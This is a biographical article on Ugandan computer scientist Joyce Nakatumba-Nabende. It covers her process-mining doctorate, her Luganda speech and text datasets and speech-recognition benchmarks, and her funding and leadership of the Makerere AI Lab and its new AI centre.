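# Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende: computer scientist and head of the Makerere AI Lab

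## Education and doctoral research in Eindhoven

Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende is a Ugandan computer scientist who teaches at Makerere University in Kampala and heads its artificial intelligence lab. She works mainly in machine learning, in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with written or spoken language. Much of her research concerns Luganda, a widely spoken Ugandan language, and other low-resource languages, which have little digital text or recorded speech for training AI systems.

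Nakatumba-Nabende's doctorate was in a different field from her later work in Uganda. At Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, she studied how people in offices get through their work, using records that office software already kept. In Uganda, she often had to start by creating the data.

### Degrees

Nakatumba-Nabende received a Bachelor of Computer Science from Mbarara University of Science and Technology in January 2005 and a master's degree in computer science from Makerere in October 2006. In Eindhoven she joined the Architecture of Information Systems group, where Wil van der Aalst and Michael Westergaard supervised her. The group specialised in process mining, which extracts facts about how an organisation works from the event logs its software keeps. Her thesis was titled *Resource-Aware Business Process Management: Analysis and Support*. In this field, a "resource"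 is usually a person. Van der Aalst (2026), in *Curriculum vitae Wil van der Aalst*, dates the defence to 7 November 2013 and lists himself as first promotor, the Dutch term for the principal supervising professor. She published in those years as Joyce Nakatumba.

It is less clear who paid for the doctorate. Makerere University's *Strengthening ICT Training and Research Capacity in the Four Public Universities* (2011) is the final report of a Dutch programme that ran from June 2007 to May 2011. The programme linked four Ugandan universities, including Makerere and Mbarara, with three Dutch ones, including Eindhoven. The University of Groningen's *IT project in Uganda* announces Dutch doctorates taken through this cooperation by two Ugandan researchers, one from Makerere and one from Gulu University. The programme is a plausible but unconfirmed sponsor of her doctorate, since her universities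 and dates fit.

### The trouble with simulated office workers

A business process is the series of steps an organisation follows to handle a case, such as an insurance claim or a permit application. Managers can build a computer simulation to estimate the effect of hiring another clerk or dropping a step. They specify the order of the steps, how often cases arrive, how long each step takes and how many staff there are, and the computer simulates thousands of cases.

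In *Business Process Simulation* (2008), van der Aalst, Nakatumba and colleagues argued that business process simulations went wrong mostly because of how they represented people. The standard tools assumed that employees were always available, worked on only one process and started each new case as soon as it arrived. Real employees divide their time among several processes, let similar tasks accumulate so they can do them together, and balance priorities that the models leave out. An analyst cannot correct for this by simply adding up part-time hours. Five managers who each give a fifth of their time to a process are not equivalent to one full-time manager, since on some days all five are free and on others none is.

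To see how much this matters, the four researchers simulated an insurance company's handling of car-damage claims. They specified three things for each employee: the share of time available for the process, the smallest block of time the employee would set aside for it, and the period over which those blocks had to fit. With staff available 40% of the time and working in blocks of five minutes, a claim took an average of about 758 minutes from start to finish. With blocks of 100 minutes, and the same staff and claims, the average rose to about 1,698 minutes. The researchers then cut both the staff's availability and the arrival rate of claims to a quarter of their earlier levels, so that employees were no busier relative to the time they had. The average rose to about 3,420 minutes. These results come from a model, so they show how sensitive the predictions are to the assumptions and don't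 establish how any real insurer behaves. But an analyst who ignores how employees divide their time could be wrong by a large factor.

Nakatumba next studied another faulty assumption listed in the same paper, which noted that "people do not work at a constant speed." The simulations drew the length of each task from a fixed probability distribution, regardless of the employee's workload. According to the Yerkes-Dodson law, from psychology, performance rises with arousal, roughly the pressure a person is under, up to some best level and then falls. If office workers follow this pattern, a simulation with constant speeds will mislead most in very quiet and very busy periods, and managers presumably most want forecasts for the busy ones.

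### Measuring workload from an event log

Van der Aalst and colleagues had cited the law without measuring it. In *Analyzing Resource Behavior Using Process Mining* (presented in 2009 and published in 2010), Nakatumba and van der Aalst tried to measure it with real data. They knew of no earlier study that had looked for the effect in this way.

They used event logs, which record who did which activity, for which case, and when. Each entry also has a type, "start" or "complete". In their small invented example, Mary starts activity A at 8:00 on 20 November 2007 and completes it at 8:13 the next morning. The method takes two quantities from entries like these.

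The first is service time, the time between the "start" event and the "complete" event. For Mary that is 24 hours and 13 minutes, because it includes all the time the task was open, even overnight, and not just the time she spent on it. The method discarded start events with no matching completion, and completions with no matching start. The software also had rules of thumb for estimating start times from completions alone.

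The second quantity is workload. Nakatumba and van der Aalst measured it by counting the tasks a person had handled over some period, after also considering a count of the tasks waiting for that person. For an event *e* at time *t*, the workload, written busy(*e*), is the number of events between *t* − *a* and *t* + *b*. The analyst chooses *a* and *b*, somewhere between one hour and 24, and can count events for a whole log, for one worker, or for one worker doing one kind of activity.

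The last step is a linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the points:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*x* + ε

Here *y* is the service time, *x* the workload, β₀ the value of *y* on the line at zero workload, β₁ the slope and ε the error. The slope is the change in service time associated with one more event in the window. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in service time that the line accounts for. They considered a fit good if R² was at least 0.7 and poor if it was below 0.5. They built the whole procedure into ProM, their group's process mining software.

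### Building permits in a Dutch municipality

For a test they used the log of a municipality's workflow system for building permits. It ran from January 2003 to November 2005 and held 2,076 cases, 67,271 events, 109 workers and 11 activities. They removed the workers and activities that appeared only rarely, counted "complete" events, and set the window at 23 hours. (The formula in print puts both ends of the window 23 hours after the event, which would leave no window at all, so the start was presumably meant to lie 23 hours before it.)

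Taking all of a worker's tasks together, the results were weak. Of the seven workers in their table, one had a good fit and five had poor ones. The picture changed when they looked at one activity at a time. Nine of the 15 combinations of worker and activity then had an R² above 0.7, and several reached 0.99. Three workers appear in both sets of results, under invented names:

| Worker | R², all tasks together | R², single activities |
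| --- | --- | --- |
| jcokkie | 0.19 | 0.61, 0.98, 0.99 |
| clijfers | 0.05 | 0.43, 0.63, 0.99 |
| pkelders | 0.03 | 0.30, 0.53, 0.99 |

For the worker called jcokkie, workload accounted for 19% of the variation in service time across all activities, but for 61% to 99% within a single activity. Mixing long and short tasks hides whatever effect workload has. The log also covered only the permit process, so a worker who looked idle in it may have been busy with something else. Nakatumba and van der Aalst thought this had lowered their figures.

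Nakatumba and van der Aalst concluded from these results that the relationship in the Yerkes-Dodson law "really exists", but the data support a weaker claim. The law describes a rise and then a fall, which a straight line cannot show, as they acknowledged when they called for more sophisticated regression. All 22 slopes they report are positive, meaning that the busier people were, the longer their tasks took. That would match the overloaded side of the curve. On the other side, where a bit of pressure makes people faster, the slope would be negative.

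The very high R² values also need some care, because the tables do not give the number of observations behind each line, and a line through a handful of points can fit almost perfectly by chance. Some lines predict impossible service times at low workloads. For one of jcokkie's activities, the equation gives a negative service time at a workload of one, the lowest possible count if the window includes the event itself. Service time is supposed to be in minutes, but some slopes are hundreds of thousands per extra event, so the unit is in doubt and only the direction and fit of the lines are usable.

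Another explanation, from the 2008 paper, is that people work in batches. A clerk might open files as they arrive and close the whole stack on Friday afternoon. Each file would then have a long service time and fall in a window with many other completions, so the regression would show a strong positive slope even if the clerk worked at the same speed all week. Someone who finished each task before opening the next would be unlikely to produce that pattern, because many completions in two days leave little time for each one. Batch work therefore seems at least as good an explanation as overload, and the study could not distinguish between them.

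The method is the part of the work that holds up. Before this, a simulation builder who suspected that workload affected speed had little evidence beyond general studies of work and stress. Nakatumba and van der Aalst showed how to estimate the effect for a particular worker and activity from data the organisation already had. They called it a first step, which seems about right.

### Back to simulation

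Nakatumba, Westergaard and van der Aalst (2012) then built the effect into the simulations themselves. *Generating Event Logs with Workload-Dependent Speeds from Simulation Models*, presented at a workshop in Gdańsk in June 2012, used simulations in which workers' speeds depended on workload to produce logs, whereas the earlier work had estimated workers' speeds from a log. Artificial logs have an advantage over a municipality's records because the researcher knows the rule that generated them and can check whether a mining technique recovers it.

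*An infrastructure for cost-effective testing of operational support algorithms* (Nakatumba, Westergaard and van der Aalst, 2012), a second paper from the same month, also used simulated people, this time to test software that advises staff while a case is still open. Such software might predict how much longer an insurance claim will take, or recommend the action that keeps a patient's treatment costs lowest. Predictions are easy to check against old cases, but recommendations are harder to test because a user who follows the advice changes the course of the case, and the old records cannot show how the changed case would have ended. Trying the software on real staff is expensive. The researchers therefore modelled user behaviour as a coloured Petri net, a kind of diagram in which tokens carrying data move through a network, and let the model operate a real workflow system with the real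 advice software attached. They could then compare algorithms under different assumptions about the users. The test is only as good as those assumptions, which was also the complaint about office simulation in 2008.

The thesis followed in November 2013, and the words "analysis" and "support" in its title match these two lines of work. In a later paper, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst observed that people designing such simulation models still left out the effect of workload on working speed.

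## Return to Makerere and the move into machine learning and African languages

After Eindhoven, Nakatumba-Nabende worked in Makerere's Department of Computer Science. Her public biographies do not give the year she joined, but she was supervising master's students by 2017. DS-I Africa, a research consortium in health data science, introduced her as a lecturer at its meeting in October and November 2022 and as a senior lecturer at its November 2024 meeting, so Makerere presumably promoted her in between.

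The staff page of Makerere University gives her teaching subjects as machine learning, data mining, data analytics and visualisation, modelling and simulation, and emerging trends in computer science. It also names three doctoral students. Jennifer Aduwo (2020) worked on recognising cassava mosaic disease in the field, Rose Nakibuule (2020) on measuring traffic speed and congestion in crowded cities, and Ronald Opio (2024) on how short-lived pollutants affect temperature and rainfall in eastern Africa. The 21 master's students chose a wider range of subjects:

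| Year | Master's students and subjects |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | Linda Namayanja (business process management in government procurement) |
| 2018 | Francis Kamuganga (academic results); Yohannes D. Woldemichael (road user surveys) |
| 2019 | Ibrahim Nuruddeen Isa (crops in satellite images); Allan Muhumuza Mutabazi (detecting honeypots, decoy computers set up for hackers) |
| 2020 | Patrick Omara (prostate cancer survival); Joel Eyamu (drug-resistant tuberculosis) |
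| 2021 | Joseph Kiwuuwa Balikuddembe and Thon Kuir Biar Ayual (rainfall prediction); Daniel Ogenrwot (software design flaws); Lillian Muyama (tuberculosis detection); David Kabiito (opinions in Ugandan social media) |
| 2022 | Ezra Alisha Rwakazooba (intestinal parasites); Kenneth Awio Ogwal (computer intrusions) |
| 2023 | Jonathan Mukiibi (topics in radio speech); Brenda Burundi Bashemera (breast cancer in ultrasound); Daniel Namanya (encryption keys) |
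| 2024 | Conrad Suuna (gender bias in Luganda–English translation); Raymond Nambale (weather forecasting); Simon Alex Twine (cleaning up noisy images); Byron Sserubiri (a poultry disease) |

Namayanja's thesis is the only one on business processes, the subject of Nakatumba-Nabende's own doctorate. Only three students, Kabiito, Mukiibi and Suuna, worked on language.

### From software engineering to machine learning

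The computer science bibliography dblp lists no papers by Nakatumba-Nabende between 2012 and 2017 (dblp team, *Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende*, 2026). When she began publishing again, she wrote mostly about how people develop software and how governments use it. In 2017 she compared software development in Sweden and Uganda with Benjamin Kanagwa and three researchers based in Sweden, Regina Hebig, Rogardt Heldal and Eric Knauss. Another 2017 paper proposed a framework for connecting Ugandan government computer systems. In 2019 she and her co-authors checked Ugandan government websites against accessibility standards. In 2020 she wrote with Knauss and others about carmakers that tried to fit quick, flexible software teams into a slower planning process.

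Her listed papers include work on machine learning from 2019, with one on detecting tuberculosis in microscope images and another on spotting words in radio broadcasts. Work on cassava followed in 2020. Language became a major subject in 2021, when she co-wrote a paper on misinformation in social media posts that mix Luganda and English. She was still publishing on software design in 2024.

She has not publicly explained the change. In Practical AI's *AI in Africa*, a 2021 podcast interview with her and her colleague Daniel Mutembesa, she said that the lab sees a need for language technology, and then "we get funding, and off we go". She also said that the lab wanted to build a speech recogniser for Luganda, found that it had no data to train one, and had to go back and collect some. An undated biography from Lacuna Fund, which pays for machine learning datasets, describes a year spent largely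 on language data and computer vision, but also lists process mining and software engineering among her interests. She seems to have added subjects as projects came along, without fully dropping her earlier ones.

### Crops, phones and radio

Cassava is a staple food in Uganda, and whiteflies spread viruses that damage it. In 2020 Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, including Ernest Mwebaze and John Quinn, wrote about using machine learning to monitor whiteflies in the field. She also worked on a program that marks dead tissue in photographs of cassava roots so breeders can score the damage. She and her co-authors published image collections for both tasks.

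The usual way to track crop disease was slow. Experts inspected fields about every 10 km along the main roads, which gave a yearly snapshot of a small part of the country (Akera, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2019, *Keyword Spotter Model for Crop Pest and Disease Monitoring from Community Radio*). With the lab's Adhoc tool, farmers instead sent in pictures of their crops by smartphone. Many had little experience with smartphones, so the lab set up a call centre to check how they were getting on.

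In 2022 Florence Nameere Kivunike, Nakatumba-Nabende and six co-authors published an assessment of whether Adhoc had helped smallholders' food security and livelihoods. Mutembesa, one of the six, had described what appears to be the same study to Practical AI the year before. The lab had worked with about 200 farmers and tracked the effects over roughly three years. He reported a "positive correlation" with use of the lab's tools, and said that about half the farmers or more had become sources of information for their neighbours. This is decent evidence that farmers used the tools but weaker evidence that the tools made them better off, since the farmers also had training and contact with experts, Mutembesa mentioned no comparison group, and some of the assessors came from the lab.

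Farmers without smartphones could still phone a radio station. Mutembesa credited Nakatumba-Nabende with leading the lab's radio work, which aimed to pick up reports of pests and diseases from talk shows. Akera and colleagues built a keyword spotter for this work, a program that detects a few chosen words and so needs much less transcribed speech than a full speech recogniser. They started with 55 popular stations and found that 19 streamed online, at least 14 of them in Luganda. Three volunteers listened to five-minute clips and noted farming terms. These terms and words from a Luganda newspaper made up a list of 193 keywords, such as *kasooli* (maize). More than 35 people then recorded the words on their own phones and laptops, amid whatever background noise there was.

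The team tested ten of the keywords, chosen at random. A neural network that looks for patterns along the sound wave classified 93% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 62% for a simpler network. These were recordings of single words, so the result is weak evidence of how well the network would find the same words in the middle of a phone-in. It is also unclear why the team trained and tested on 28,792 samples, when the average they aimed for, ten recordings of each of 193 words, would make about 1,930. If they made altered copies of the recordings, and copies of one recording ended up in both training and test sets, the 93% would be too high.

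### Building a speech dataset from nothing

Researchers need many hours of speech with matching text to train a full speech recogniser. Nakatumba-Nabende and her colleagues collected this for Luganda by having volunteers read sentences aloud and linguists transcribe what people said on the radio.

In *Building Text and Speech Benchmark Datasets and Models for Low-Resourced East African Languages*, Nakatumba-Nabende, Babirye and colleagues (2024) describe how they collected text in Luganda, Acholi, Lumasaba, Runyankore-Rukiga and Swahili. They drew on Wikipedia, storybooks, novels, teachers' guides, radio transcripts and Bible translations, and asked linguists and other native speakers to write new sentences. Some contributors had no computer and wrote on paper, so the team typed up their work. For translation they also needed English sentences. Copying these from published sources risked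 breaching copyright, so writers used the originals as prompts for simpler sentences of 4 to 14 words, without digits or abbreviations. Translators put 40,000 of them into each of the five languages, and a second person checked each translation. The team also built a separate single-language collection for each language, with 400,000 sentences in Luganda, 200,000 in Swahili and about 40,000 in each of the others.

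The team then collected recordings, in Luganda and Swahili only, through Common Voice, Mozilla's website where volunteers read sentences aloud and others check that the recordings match the text. The work was part of a partnership with GIZ, the German development agency, that began in 2019, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Creating community-driven datasets*. Luganda went live on the site in September 2020. University students and Luganda teachers met to record until Covid-19 lockdowns moved them online. The project then gave them weekly internet data and paid monthly cash prizes to the most active.

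The early Luganda speakers were mostly young. To add older speakers and more accents and dialects, the team went to the counties of the Buganda kingdom, where county chiefs recruited people over 40. The share of the collection from people known to be 40 or older rose from about 9% in the 2022 figures to about 14% in the 2024 ones, so the data still skewed young. By then Luganda had 582 recorded hours from more than 646 people, and volunteers had checked 438 of those hours. Swahili had 1,100 hours, but volunteers had checked only 393 of them. Mozilla's licence also limited the collection because it allows only sentences in the public domain, so Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues built their own app, Yogera, to record other sentences.

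*The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus* (Mukiibi, Katumba and colleagues, 2022), with Nakatumba-Nabende as third author, describes a collection of Luganda radio broadcasts, in which callers don't sound much like people reading short sentences. The team recorded more than ten online stations from six in the morning until eleven at night, for at least three months. Software picked out the stretches likely to contain speech. Linguists then transcribed every word, spelling out numbers and titles and tagging laughter and "um". They had to deal with music, bad phone lines and people talking over each other. The team checked a random sample of each transcriber's work and found errors in 0.3% of words.

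This gave the lab 120.7 hours of transcribed radio for its own model, but the team had permission to release only 20. The published corpus has 155 hours, so most of it is audio without text. Its licence forbids commercial use and sharing altered versions. Makerere AI Lab's *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus* (2022), on the repository Zenodo, describes the corpus as publicly available but is labelled "restricted".

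### Word error rate and the first Luganda models

Researchers usually judge a speech recogniser by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with a correct one and count the words it substituted (*S*), deleted (*D*) and inserted (*I*). Then they divide by *N*, the number of words the speaker said:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose someone says "the farmer sold all her maize on Friday" and the program writes "the farmer sold her maze on a Friday". The program has deleted "all", replaced "maize" with "maze" and inserted "a". Three errors in eight words is an error rate of 37.5%. The rate can pass 100% if the program inserts enough extra words. One wrong letter also makes a whole word wrong, which raises the rate more for languages like Luganda, which often pack into one word what English spreads over several.

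Mukiibi and colleagues did not have enough Luganda recordings to train a speech recognition model from scratch, so they took one that already recognised English and trained it further, first on Kinyarwanda, a related language with far more recordings, and then on Luganda. They also added a language model, trained on written text to predict which words tend to follow each other, to help the recogniser choose between similar sounds.

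Trained on 82.7 hours of radio, the model had an error rate of 65.1% on a station that was not in its training data. The second version used 107.1 hours of radio, 162.4 hours of Common Voice recordings and about six times as many sentences for the language model. Its error rate was 47% on radio and 33% on Common Voice. Because the team added speech and text at the same time, these results don't show which helped more.

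The model was meant to find mentions of Covid-19, which it could do despite an error rate of 47%, far too high for a readable transcript. The first version found the keyword in 91 of the 112 clips that contained one, with no false alarms in the 122 clips that did not. The team then made the program favour the chosen keywords, which raised the number found to 98 but caused six false alarms, all for *kolona* (corona). Mukiibi and colleagues report that the F-score, which combines missed words and false alarms in one number, rose from 0.89 to 0.94. The F-scores calculated from their counts are about 0.90 and 0.91, so the change made little difference overall. The model also made more errors with women's voices, a problem that Nakatumba-Nabende took up in her later work on bias.

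### Other uses of the data

The sentences and recordings were useful for more than speech recognition. Babirye's *Building Text and Speech Datasets for Low Resourced Languages*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reports translation models with BLEU scores of 37 from English to Luganda and 36.8 from Luganda to English. BLEU rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it overlaps with a human one.

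In *Building a Luganda Text-to-Speech Model From Crowdsourced Data*, Kagumire, Katumba and Nakatumba-Nabende (2024) used the Common Voice recordings to build a system that reads Luganda text aloud. Such systems normally learn from studio recordings of one person. The researchers instead chose several volunteers with similar intonation and cleaned up their audio. Nine native speakers rated the resulting speech 3.55 on average on a five-point scale, compared with a published score of 2.5 for an earlier model. Nine is a small number of listeners, and if different people rated the earlier model, that could explain part of the difference in scores.

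Nakatumba-Nabende also worked on MasakhaNER, a 2021 dataset from Masakhane, a volunteer network of African language researchers. It is used to train programs to find names of people, places and organisations in African-language text. She is 15th of 61 authors, and 35th of 45 on the 2022 sequel, MasakhaNER 2.0. The author lists don't show who did what, but she probably helped with the Luganda part of the 2021 dataset, since several members of her lab are also listed as authors.

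### Speech recognition since 2025

By 2025 there were several large speech models that other teams could adapt, and the practical question was which to choose and how much data to collect. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, with Nakatumba-Nabende as last author, compared four of them in 13 languages. Three came from Meta (XLS-R, W2v-BERT and MMS) and one from OpenAI (Whisper). The researchers trained each on growing amounts of transcribed speech, from one hour up to 400 for Swahili, and kept the test recordings the same throughout. They also tried XLS-R and W2v-BERT with a separate language model (LM in the table). These are the word error rates for Luganda, in per cent:

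| Hours of training speech | XLS-R | XLS-R with LM | W2v-BERT | W2v-BERT with LM | Whisper | MMS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 93 | 84 | 56 | 38 | 99 | 59 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 49 | 29 | 48 | 51 |
| 50 | 50 | 29 | 44 | 22 | 30 | 48 |
| 200 | 41 | 17 | 40 | 16 | 20 | 43 |

W2v-BERT did slightly better with one hour of transcribed speech and a language model than with 200 hours and no language model. This matters for anyone planning a dataset, because text is much cheaper to collect than transcribed speech. But adding a language model does not always help, and for Bemba, a Zambian language, it raised the error rate of XLS-R with 20 hours of transcribed speech from 50% to 61%, probably because the language model's training text was too unlike the recorded conversations.

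The "one hour" figure also needs a qualification, because W2v-BERT had already been trained on about 370 hours of Luganda without transcripts, and MMS on 407 hours from Common Voice, the collection that Nakatumba-Nabende's lab had helped to build. This is good evidence that others used the lab's data, but the models would do worse on a language with no recordings at all. The researchers left Kinyarwanda out of the XLS-R and W2v-BERT tests because those models might already have been trained on the test material. They kept Luganda in, although the same concern applies to it to some extent.

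The paper's abstract lists MMS and W2v-BERT as the best models when there is very little training data, but its conclusion lists Whisper and MMS. The abstract is right, at least for one hour of training data, where MMS had the lowest error rate in seven languages and W2v-BERT in the other six.

Imam, Belay and colleagues (2025), with Nakatumba-Nabende as the eighth of ten authors, reviewed 71 studies from January 2020 to July 2025 in *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages*. They found 74 datasets covering 111 languages, but 18 of the datasets had less than ten hours of speech and another 17 gave no size. Fewer than 15% of the studies provided what others need to reproduce them. The review gives two totals for the speech available, 11,206 hours and 33,197 hours. The difference almost exactly matches the size of one Kinyarwanda collection from YouTube, which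 has no transcripts, so the lower figure is the better guide. The selection of studies is harder to follow, because the team started with 2,062 records and the exclusions it lists would leave 958, not 71.

*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson et al., 2026), a much larger dataset released in February 2026, contains speech in 27 African languages that Google Research collected with African partners between 2021 and 2024. Nakatumba-Nabende is one of five Makerere authors. The university handled five of the 19 languages for speech recognition, presumably the five Ugandan ones, and four for computer-generated speech. Volunteers described pictures in their own words, which sounds more natural than reading aloud. These recordings include about 2,340 transcribed hours from 5,021 people and about 11,760 hours without transcripts. The partners kept ownership of what they collected.

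Researchers outside Makerere were using WAXAL within months. In June, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) trained several models on it for *WaxalNet*. Their best error rate for Luganda was 11.2%. The rates for the other Ugandan languages were higher, at 31.2% for Runyankole, 33.1% for Acholi, 42.8% for Soga and 45.0% for Masaaba (the Lumasaba of the 2024 paper).

The Luganda figure is far below the 47% of 2022, but the recordings are different, and speech describing a picture is easier to transcribe than a radio argument. When Olufemi and colleagues tested the same Luganda model on sentences read aloud, its error rate was 51.3%, up from 43.7% before they trained it on WAXAL. The model also needs 10.5 GB of memory and runs four to five times slower than speech on a single processor thread, which rules out most phones.

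## Leading the Makerere AI Lab

In June 2019 Makerere announced that Nakatumba-Nabende had won US$100,000 from the Gates Foundation to search village radio broadcasts for reports of crop pests and diseases. Wamai (2019), in *Dr. Nakatumba-Nabende wins US$100k Gates Foundation Grand Challenges Explorations Grant*, already described her as head of the Makerere AI Lab, which is in the Department of Computer Science. She had taken over a lab that others started while she was in Eindhoven.

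### Quinn, Mwebaze and the handover

At the launch of a new AI centre in March 2025, Nakatumba-Nabende said that the lab's work had begun under John Quinn and Ernest Mwebaze, two machine learning researchers on Makerere's staff. Makerere University's *Makerere Launches AI and Data Science Centre to Drive Africa’s Technological Development* (2025) gives 2011 as the starting year, but Wamai, in an undated article for the university's endowment fund, puts the founding at around 2009.

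The earlier date fits the research better. Quinn joined Makerere as a lecturer in 2007. *Cops, Crops and Mobile Phones* (Quinn, 2009), presented at Microsoft Research in Cambridge in July 2009, described three machine learning projects already under way in Kampala: predicting disease outbreaks, monitoring traffic from CCTV images and diagnosing crop diseases from pictures. The group may have formally become a lab in 2011, but neither university account explains the difference in dates.

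Mwebaze (2022) writes that he was head and technical lead of the group from 2015 to 2018, after which he worked at Google's AI lab in Accra until 2020. Nakatumba-Nabende therefore took over between 2018 and June 2019. It is unclear how the department chose her.

Quinn also went to Google in Ghana, after working on radio analysis for the United Nations in Kampala. According to Sunbird AI's *John Quinn*, he leads a Google team that uses satellite images to add African buildings and roads to Google Maps. Both men, former leaders of the lab, now work on much the same language problems as Nakatumba-Nabende. They are directors of Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that Mwebaze co-founded in 2019 and runs. In July 2026 Quinn returned to Makerere to announce Sunbird's new language models, which cover 67 African languages, 31 of them Ugandan, according to Makerere University's *Makerere Hosts Africa’s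 2026 Data Science Gathering, Calls for Greater AI Investment* (2026).

### Keeping the lab open

Tonny Oyana was then principal of the College of Computing and Information Sciences, which includes the department. "We were worried about the lab collapsing," he said at the 2025 launch. He credited Nakatumba-Nabende with finding the resources to keep it growing.

Oyana did not say when or why the college had been worried, but the years around the handover seem likely. He recalled in Makerere University's *A Defining Moment for CoCIS* (2026) that when he took office in 2017, the college owed about 1.8 billion Ugandan shillings (roughly US$500,000) and people were coming to him to be paid. The lab's head then left for Google. Makerere University's *CoCIS Newsletter* (2026) reports, without giving dates, that Oyana also spoke of a "major staff exodus" from the college. A compliment at a ceremony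 is weak evidence that the lab nearly closed, but there is better evidence that Nakatumba-Nabende raised money.

Makerere University lists seven grants on her staff page, with their funders and years but not the amounts or her role in each. The table adds the 2019 radio grant and the grant from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) for the centre launched in 2025.

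| Funder | Purpose | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates Foundation | Cassava breeding | 2018–2024 |
| Gates Foundation | Crop surveillance from radio and photographs (US$100,000, awarded to her) | From 2019 |
| International Potato Center | Sweetpotato breeding and seed systems | 2021–2024 |
| Gates Foundation | ChatGPT as a source of advice for smallholder farmers | 2023–2024 |
| Google | Responsible AI for large language models | 2023–2024 |
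| Initiative Prospective Agricole et Rurale (Senegal) | Gender bias in speech recognition | 2023–2024 |
| Fogarty International Center, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Tuberculosis in Kampala households | 2023–2026 |
| Gates Foundation | Comparing speech recognition models for African languages | 2024–2025 |
| IDRC and FCDO | The new AI centre (C$1,000,000, with her as principal investigator) | 48 months, still active |

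The sums and roles probably vary a lot. In the cassava and sweetpotato projects, the lab supported plant breeders by automating some of their inspection work. In the radio project, she was the named winner. The ambitious plan was for software to monitor local broadcasts in several languages and accents, combine them with farmers' photographs, and report outbreaks in close to real time. The published radio work on Luganda keywords, described above, achieved only part of that plan.

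The table does not include Lacuna Fund. Nakatumba-Nabende is an adviser on the fund's Language Technical Advisory Panel, but that doesn't make her a grantee.

Five of the seven grants on her staff page ended in 2024, and four of the seven spanned no more than two calendar years. A lab head funded this way has to replace much of the money every year or two, and a doctorate usually takes longer than that. The newest publications on the page date from 2024, so she may well have won later grants that it doesn't list.

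### The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science

Nakatumba-Nabende started the Makerere University Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science (Mak-CAD), which launched on 13 March 2025. It works through two existing labs, the Makerere AI Lab and the Marconi Lab, a machine learning lab in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering.

According to IDRC's *Makerere University Artificial Intelligence for Development Research Lab*, Mak-CAD is meant to use the grant to do research in health, agriculture, climate and NLP, train people to build and use AI responsibly, and strengthen a network of similar labs in Africa. The grant is part of a five-year programme that IDRC and the FCDO run together. The grant averages C$250,000 a year, which is not much for four research fields and two labs. Its main advantage over most of her other grants may be that it lasts four years,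 long enough to support a doctoral student for most of a degree.

Ten graduate students received scholarships at the launch. Odyek (2025), in *Makerere University AI research hub to tackle Uganda's devt needs*, reported that Mak-CAD would train 13 master's and doctoral students, so the centre either expected more recruits or counted some supported by other funders. Nakatumba-Nabende said at the launch that the lab was "moving towards establishing" a centre. This was probably accurate, since the launch brought a name, a grant and scholarships to two labs that already existed.

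### Is anyone using the research?

Nakatumba-Nabende told the same audience that the lab's three aims were to advance the science, train students and make the research useful in practice. People often ask her whether the lab's research is being used, and she called this question the lab's guiding principle.

It is easier to show that people use the lab's datasets than its tools. Researchers elsewhere have published papers on models they trained with Luganda recordings that the lab helped collect. Among the tools, Wamai describes Kudu, a service that matched farmers with buyers by text message and logged offers and requests worth more than US$1 million in 2013. That was before Nakatumba-Nabende led the lab, and the figure includes trades that people proposed but may not have completed, so actual trade may have been far lower.

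Lab technicians look for malaria parasites in blood under a microscope, which is slow and tiring. The Makerere AI Lab attached a smartphone to the eyepiece and wrote software to examine the image. According to Wamai, this cut the time for a diagnosis from 30 minutes to five at two Kampala hospitals, Kiruddu and Mulago. Those figures imply a saving of 83%, but Alfred Andama, who had gathered data for the project in hospitals and health centres, said in May 2024 that the software could save 25% of the time spent on malaria microscopy (Makerere University, 2024). The two men may have been measuring different things, such as the time for one slide and the time for a technician's whole workload. Even so, Andama's figure is the safer one to plan with, and it was still a projection.

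At the same event, Quinn suggested that few university tools spread because AI systems often need support for longer than an academic project lasts, and because "pilotitis", an excessive focus on prototypes, uses up money without producing anything that works at scale. Grants of one or two years make this worse, because they pay for a prototype and then stop. Wamai also thought the lab's inventions had lacked the attention and advocacy needed to take them further.

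AirQo, which makes low-cost air quality monitors, began as a Makerere research project in 2015, became a company and started manufacturing in 2019. Uganda now has more than 187 of its monitors, and the network covers more than 12 African cities. Nakatumba-Nabende mentioned air quality monitoring in her launch speech as an example of useful AI research, but AirQo is the project of her colleague Engineer Bainomugisha ("Engineer" is his first name).

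### Foreign funders and the choice of problems

None of the nine grants in the table came from a Ugandan funder. Srinivasan (2021), in *Uganda’s Homegrown AI*, an excerpt from a 2019 book, argued that dependence on foreign funding can distort research. He wrote that the lab studies local crops, diseases and communities with foreign money, so it "may not always be answering the 'right' questions". He drew on conversations with Daniel Mutembesa, the lab researcher who later appeared with Nakatumba-Nabende on Practical AI. Mutembesa told him that Ugandans are "forced to follow the funding and the rules of the funder".

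Mutembesa was talking about Ugandan technology, research, education and health in general, and Srinivasan applied the point to the lab. He gave no example of a project the lab had taken up or dropped to please a funder. He also accepted that some outside money, including Google's, had helped develop the lab. He did not think the researchers could easily escape by starting companies, because the government gave entrepreneurs almost no support and research jobs offered a more secure income.

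Nakatumba-Nabende does not seem to have answered him directly. The closest thing to a reply is the lab's stated method, which is to start with a pressing local problem, then look for a suitable computing technique, and finally tie the project to the people it should help. She has also given local reasons for working on farming, writing on a University of Cambridge website that agriculture employs 80% of Uganda's working population and that most of the country's farmland depends on rain (Nakatumba-Nabende, 2024).

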